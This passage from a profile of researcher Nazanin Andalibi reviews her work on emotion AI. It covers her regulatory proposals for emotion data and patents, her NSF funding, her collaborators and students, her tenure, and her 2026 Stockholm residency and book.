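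Andalibi joined developers of emotion AI on a panel for CSCW in November 2024, which Howell moderated. The other panelists included Rosalind Picard, the MIT professor who founded affective computing in the 1990s; Daniel McDuff, a Google researcher who works on sensing for health and wellbeing; Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California, who studies how software could predict when a conversation between team members or with a customer is turning into a conflict, and how it could teach people to handle one; and Luke Stark of Western University, who is writing a history of emotion in computer science.

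*What should we do with Emotion AI?* (2024), a panel proposal by Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, summarizes supporters' hopes that emotion AI will improve education and customer service, make hiring fairer, and make workplaces safer. It also mentions research on possible benefits for caregiving, psychotherapy and coping with discrimination. One system, MeetingCoach, analyzes sentiment in video calls to encourage more inclusive meetings.

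In the abstract of her 2024 talk, *How to optimize what matters most?*, Picard says that research on emotional signals from the surface of the skin has contributed to wearable devices that help save lives. Andalibi's argument about employers has little force against a device that someone chooses to wear for their own health. But the example is better evidence that the sensors are useful than that software can tell what people feel.

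Picard is worried too. In an interview quoted in the proposal, she said some uses of the technology troubled her so deeply that she was pulling back from things she could be doing. She asked how the field could go ahead with safeguards that protect people. So her disagreement with the critics is partly about which uses to allow and whether safeguards can work.

Andalibi has also studied whether people accept emotion AI more for some purposes than for others. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, she and Roemmich gave people scenarios that varied the input data and covered 14 purposes meant to benefit workers or patients. The uses were again hypothetical, though, and an employer that collects data for a purpose people accept may later use it for one they don't.

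Roemmich and colleagues say that science has not firmly established whether emotion AI improves results for organizations. Supporters and critics therefore both rely heavily on predictions about workplaces that few researchers have been able to observe.

### What she wants from regulators

Andalibi believes the United States should regulate both emotion AI and emotion data. According to HCAMag's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?*, no federal law specifically governs emotion AI in the workplace. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is a partial precedent. It banned most private employers from using lie detectors, another technology said to reveal what people hide.

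In her Interactions essay, Andalibi repeats her 2020 call to treat emotion data as sensitive and asks for US regulation that does so. The rule would cover inferences as well as direct statements, whether or not the data identify the person. A company could therefore not avoid the rule by inferring emotions it had not asked about. But almost any online behavior can reveal something about mood, so lawmakers would need a clear test for when ordinary data become emotion data. She also wants privacy over emotion to be a civil right, extending the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument for a right to intimate privacy.

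She cites the European Union's ban on emotion AI in workplaces and education, which has exceptions for medical and safety uses, as a model to improve on. UMSI quotes her calling it "a step in the right direction" but not perfect. She wants US rules to follow the EU and also cover other high-stakes settings, such as healthcare. The ban is part of the AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, but the Act's prohibitions did not apply until February 2, 2025, about a month before her essay appeared. The essay gives the earlier date for the ban taking effect. Ingber and Andalibi returned to the subject at FAccT in June 2025 with *Regulating Emotion AI in the United States*, which draws on empirical research, according to its subtitle.

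Andalibi's most unusual proposal is to change how the US patent office reviews applications. She would have it expand its test of whether an invention is useful by asking applicants how they evaluated a system, on which populations, and with what results. She would also have it require audits before deployment, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical products. These changes could discourage exaggerated claims, but a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention. A company can usually sell a product without one, so the audits would need legal force beyond the patent system.

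Audits also fit poorly with her central argument. They could catch inaccurate or biased software, but she holds that even accurate, unbiased software can invade privacy and add emotional labor. In 2023, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi concluded that neither technical nor policy solutions could mitigate many of these harms, and advocated "critical refusal" of the technology. If they are right, a ban like the EU's would address the problem more directly than an audit that a well-made system could pass.

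## Who funds the work, who does it with her, and what is her position now?

The NSF has paid for much of Andalibi's research on emotion AI. She has two known NSF grants, the exploratory one from 2020 and a much larger CAREER award. Her doctoral advisor, Andrea Forte, won the same kind of five-year grant a decade earlier.

### What the CAREER award is for

The University of Michigan announced the CAREER award on February 22, 2023. *Nazanin Andalibi receives prestigious NSF CAREER award* (Hindi, 2023) gives the project's title as "Emotion Artificial Intelligence in the Future of Work: A Privacy and Relational Ethics Lens". Relational ethics means judging a technology by how it affects relationships between people, starting with the people it is most likely to harm. In a call center, that would mean asking how software that reports on a worker's mood affects her relationship with her manager,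 as well as whether the reports are correct.

The project covers workplaces and hiring interviews, with particular attention to marginalized workers and job seekers. Andalibi said scholars had already criticized emotion AI over validity, privacy, accuracy and bias, yet it was still being developed and used "without adequate regulation or public input". She hoped to challenge this in other settings too. Her University of Michigan School of Information profile now describes the grant as a study of "high stakes contexts", which is broader than the grant's title and could include healthcare.

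She also said her pilot work with Kat Roemmich, then a doctoral student, showed that companies were increasingly using emotion AI to make decisions about job candidates. If she meant their analysis of vendors' claims, that analysis is good evidence of what vendors were selling but much weaker evidence of how many employers had bought it.

The profile puts the award at $649,124, or about $130,000 a year. Andalibi told Digital Futures, without giving a breakdown, that awards like this one had let her train and mentor PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, share the work through conferences and collaborations, and pay participants for their time and expertise. In 2023 she told Hindi that critical work in computing "can be challenging" and that she was thankful for the signal of support from other scholars.

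The 2020 grant supported at least one of the workplace studies that appeared in April 2023, the survey of 395 people. The CAREER award came too late to pay for any of them. The NSF's record of *Distinguishing Emotion AI* (2025) lists a different grant, number 2236674, which is almost certainly the CAREER award. NSF award numbers begin with the last two digits of the proposal year, and 2022 fits a grant announced in early 2023.

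### A gap in the total

The two grants total $888,178, but Digital Futures puts her NSF funding at $1.16 million, about $272,000 more, on its page about her 2026 residency in Stockholm. Neither her school profile nor the university's announcements mention a third NSF award or a supplement that would explain the difference.

The $1.16 million covers only NSF money, though Andalibi has had other funders, including Michigan's Digital Studies Institute and its Institute for Research on Women and Gender. So far, $888,178 of the NSF total can be matched to particular grants. The rest may come from a colleague's grant on which she is a co-investigator, since academics often count some or all of such grants, or from a newer award that her profile doesn't list yet.

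It is also unclear whether the CAREER grant is still active. Five years from the announcement would be early 2028. Her profile describes the grant in the present tense, but the university used nearly the same sentence in its May 2025 promotion notice, so the wording is weak evidence that the grant is still active. Neither the profile nor the notice gives an end date.

### The research group

A University of Michigan profile from when Andalibi was an assistant professor says she directs a group called Marginality in Socio-technical Systems (MiSTS). Her current school profile doesn't mention the group.

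In HCI, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Andalibi is the last author of most of the group's emotion AI papers, which suggests that she set the direction of this research while students and postdoctoral researchers did much of the interviewing, analysis and writing.

Roemmich was the student most involved in the emotion AI research. She was first author of the 2021 paper on wellbeing interventions, the interview study of 15 workers and the mental healthcare paper. She finished her doctorate in 2025. In *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, Roemmich (2025) names Florian Schaub as her advisor and committee chair. Andalibi was not on the committee, but Roemmich thanks her among the colleagues who contributed to the research. She also credits both NSF grants.

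Roemmich also develops the group's ideas about emotional privacy in her dissertation. Contextual integrity, the theory the group had used in 2023, ties privacy to the norms of a setting, which is a problem if those norms get worse. If mood monitoring became normal in call centers, for example, a worker could no longer object that it broke the norms there. Roemmich proposes human dignity as a moral minimum that applies in every setting, and tests the idea on cases including Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and Replika, a companion chatbot. In her concluding chapter, she asks whether emotional privacy needs to be listed as a separate right, reconsidering the proposal she had made with Schaub and Andalibi two years before.

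Andalibi advises Nadia Karizat, a doctoral candidate. In *Emotion Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Applications*, Karizat describes her role as helping to carry out projects that speculate about the technology's ethical implications. She led the study of mental health patent applications, written with Andalibi, Alexandra Vinson and Shobita Parthasarathy. The study treats patents as evidence of the future their inventors imagine, which lets researchers raise objections before hospitals buy the technology. Karizat also led the papers on reproductive privacy and dating apps, so she has worked on both emotion AI and the older research on social media and stigma.

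Shanley Corvite and Roemmich were equal first authors of the workplace survey. Cassidy Pyle was first author of the interview study with job seekers, and both Corvite and Pyle worked on the mental healthcare paper. Roemmich thanks Corvite, Pyle and Karizat as friends and collaborators, but doesn't say what positions Corvite and Pyle held.

Karen Boyd was a postdoctoral scholar at Michigan when she led the analysis of 86 workplace patent applications. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) opens with an application for a system that would store measures of employees' tiredness, stress, anger and "disrespect" on a server for analysis. The example helps explain why the group studied patents, because an employer would be unlikely to describe its plans so bluntly to researchers.

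Alexis Shore Ingber, another postdoctoral researcher, brought expertise in privacy law and experimental methods. According to Syracuse University's *Alexis Ingber*, she tests whether regulations and design changes protect people's privacy. She worked with Andalibi on the survey of public attitudes, the review of technical safeguards and the paper on US regulation. She is now an assistant professor at Syracuse, where she teaches communications law.

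Among the faculty, Schaub co-wrote *Emotion AI at Work* and advised Roemmich. Oliver Haimson has worked with Andalibi since the Reddit studies, when both were doctoral students. More recently, they have studied attitudes toward AI.

### Awards and public roles

The workplace survey by Corvite and colleagues won a Best Paper Award at CSCW in 2023, an honor for the top 1 percent of papers. Andalibi has also received the University of Michigan School of Information's Faculty Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Award, but her profile doesn't give the year. In February 2025 the school described her as "recently named one of 100 brilliant women in AI ethics", also without giving the year.

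She is an associate editor of ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction, a leading HCI journal. In that role she oversees the review of submitted papers, which gives her some influence over what the field publishes. She also helps organize conferences. Her older profile lists her as a member of SIGCHI CARES, a team that supports people who encounter harassment or discrimination in the HCI research community.

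Two of her best-known public appearances came within seven weeks in 2022. On September 17 she gave the keynote at Reddit's third annual Mod Summit, an online event for its forum moderators. The talk was titled "The Promises and Perils of Online Communities for Social Support and Wellbeing", according to the Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Nazanin Andalibi to give keynote speech at Reddit’s Mod Summit*. Andalibi said she was excited to address people "so well-positioned to make practical changes". Moderators decide what members may post in forums like the ones she had studied on sexual abuse.

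As a doctoral student, Andalibi was a research intern at Yahoo. According to her older profile, her work there contributed directly to communication products that the company launched.

The other appearance was at PrivacyCon, a research meeting held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Spall (2022) announced that Andalibi would speak on November 1 about "Emotion AI and the Future of Work", on a panel about consumer surveillance. The talk drew on two NSF-supported papers that were not yet published. It is probably the "invited remarks" at the FTC that Digital Futures mentions without a date. The invitation shows that the agency wanted to hear the research, but not that the research changed any policy. Digital Futures also says that numerous policy documents cite her work, but doesn't name any.

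### Tenure

Michigan's Board of Regents approved Andalibi's promotion on May 15, 2025, effective August 25. Hindi gives her new rank as associate professor with tenure. Andalibi had been an assistant professor for six years. The university's *Recommendations for Promotions* (2025) lists her among ten tenure-track faculty at the School of Information. The regents approved Haimson's promotion at the same meeting.

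Andalibi teaches courses in algorithms and online communities. Her school profile also lists affiliations with the Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing, the Digital Studies Institute, and the Center for Social Media Responsibility. Her older profile also listed her as an assistant professor at the Digital Studies Institute, but Digital Futures now lists her as affiliate faculty there. The 2025 promotion notice also lists the institute among her affiliations and shows a new rank for her only at the School of Information, whereas Haimson also received one in digital studies.

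There is no sign that she has changed posts since the summer of 2026.

### Stockholm and the book

From March 1 to June 30, 2026, Andalibi was a scholar in residence at Digital Futures, founded by KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Stockholm University and the research institute RISE. Her host was Kia Höök, a KTH professor who works on affect and computing. Andalibi credits Höök with showing that "non-reductive approaches" to affect are possible. A reductive system turns a person's heart rate or voice into a label such as "sad", while a non-reductive one might show people traces of their day and let them decide what they felt.

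In Stockholm she co-led a workshop, "Designing Care, Refusing Harm: Feminist Red and Green Lines for AI in Gendered ...", and gave a seminar, "Emotion AI: Utopian Promises, Dystopian Realities". At the workshop, researchers and practitioners discussed which uses of AI in gendered health to rule out and which to encourage. A slide on the red lines covered cases where AI can harm women and gender minorities. Andalibi said the organizers planned to continue the work and share the results. The workshop's subject combines her research on reproductive health with her criticism of AI, and she said her endometriosis project closely matched work already under way in Sweden.

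Her main task during the residency was a book about AI systems that claim to infer or predict human affect, along with what Digital Futures calls "other socially and culturally situated phenomena", so its scope may be wider than emotion AI. Andalibi told the interviewer that affect is neither easy to measure nor fully knowable. If it is not fully knowable, better sensors and more data will not be enough to fix these systems. This goes further than her argument that accurate software would still do harm, because it implies that such software might never be fully accurate. She said the book would also consider alternatives, and that the spread of generative AI into everyday life had made the subject more urgent.

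When she gave the interview, she was still "in the mess" of writing. She mentioned an editor, which suggests a publisher is involved, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a publisher's name or publication date.

She was also recruiting a postdoctoral fellow. The University of Michigan's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow* advertises a one-year position with her, starting September 1, 2026, with a possible extension of up to two years. The topics include AI and social platforms, health, surveillance, identity and justice. According to the notice, the job will probably suit scholars with "a critical approach to computing", and skill in interviews, focus groups, surveys and experiments is desirable but not required. The notice doesn't indicate whether anyone has taken the job.

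An NSF award that the notice doesn't name will pay for the position. The full three years would run until the end of August 2029, well after the CAREER grant's five years should be over. The money may come from the award missing from her known total, or the university may expect the grant to be extended, or it may have allowed for renewals that it cannot yet fund.
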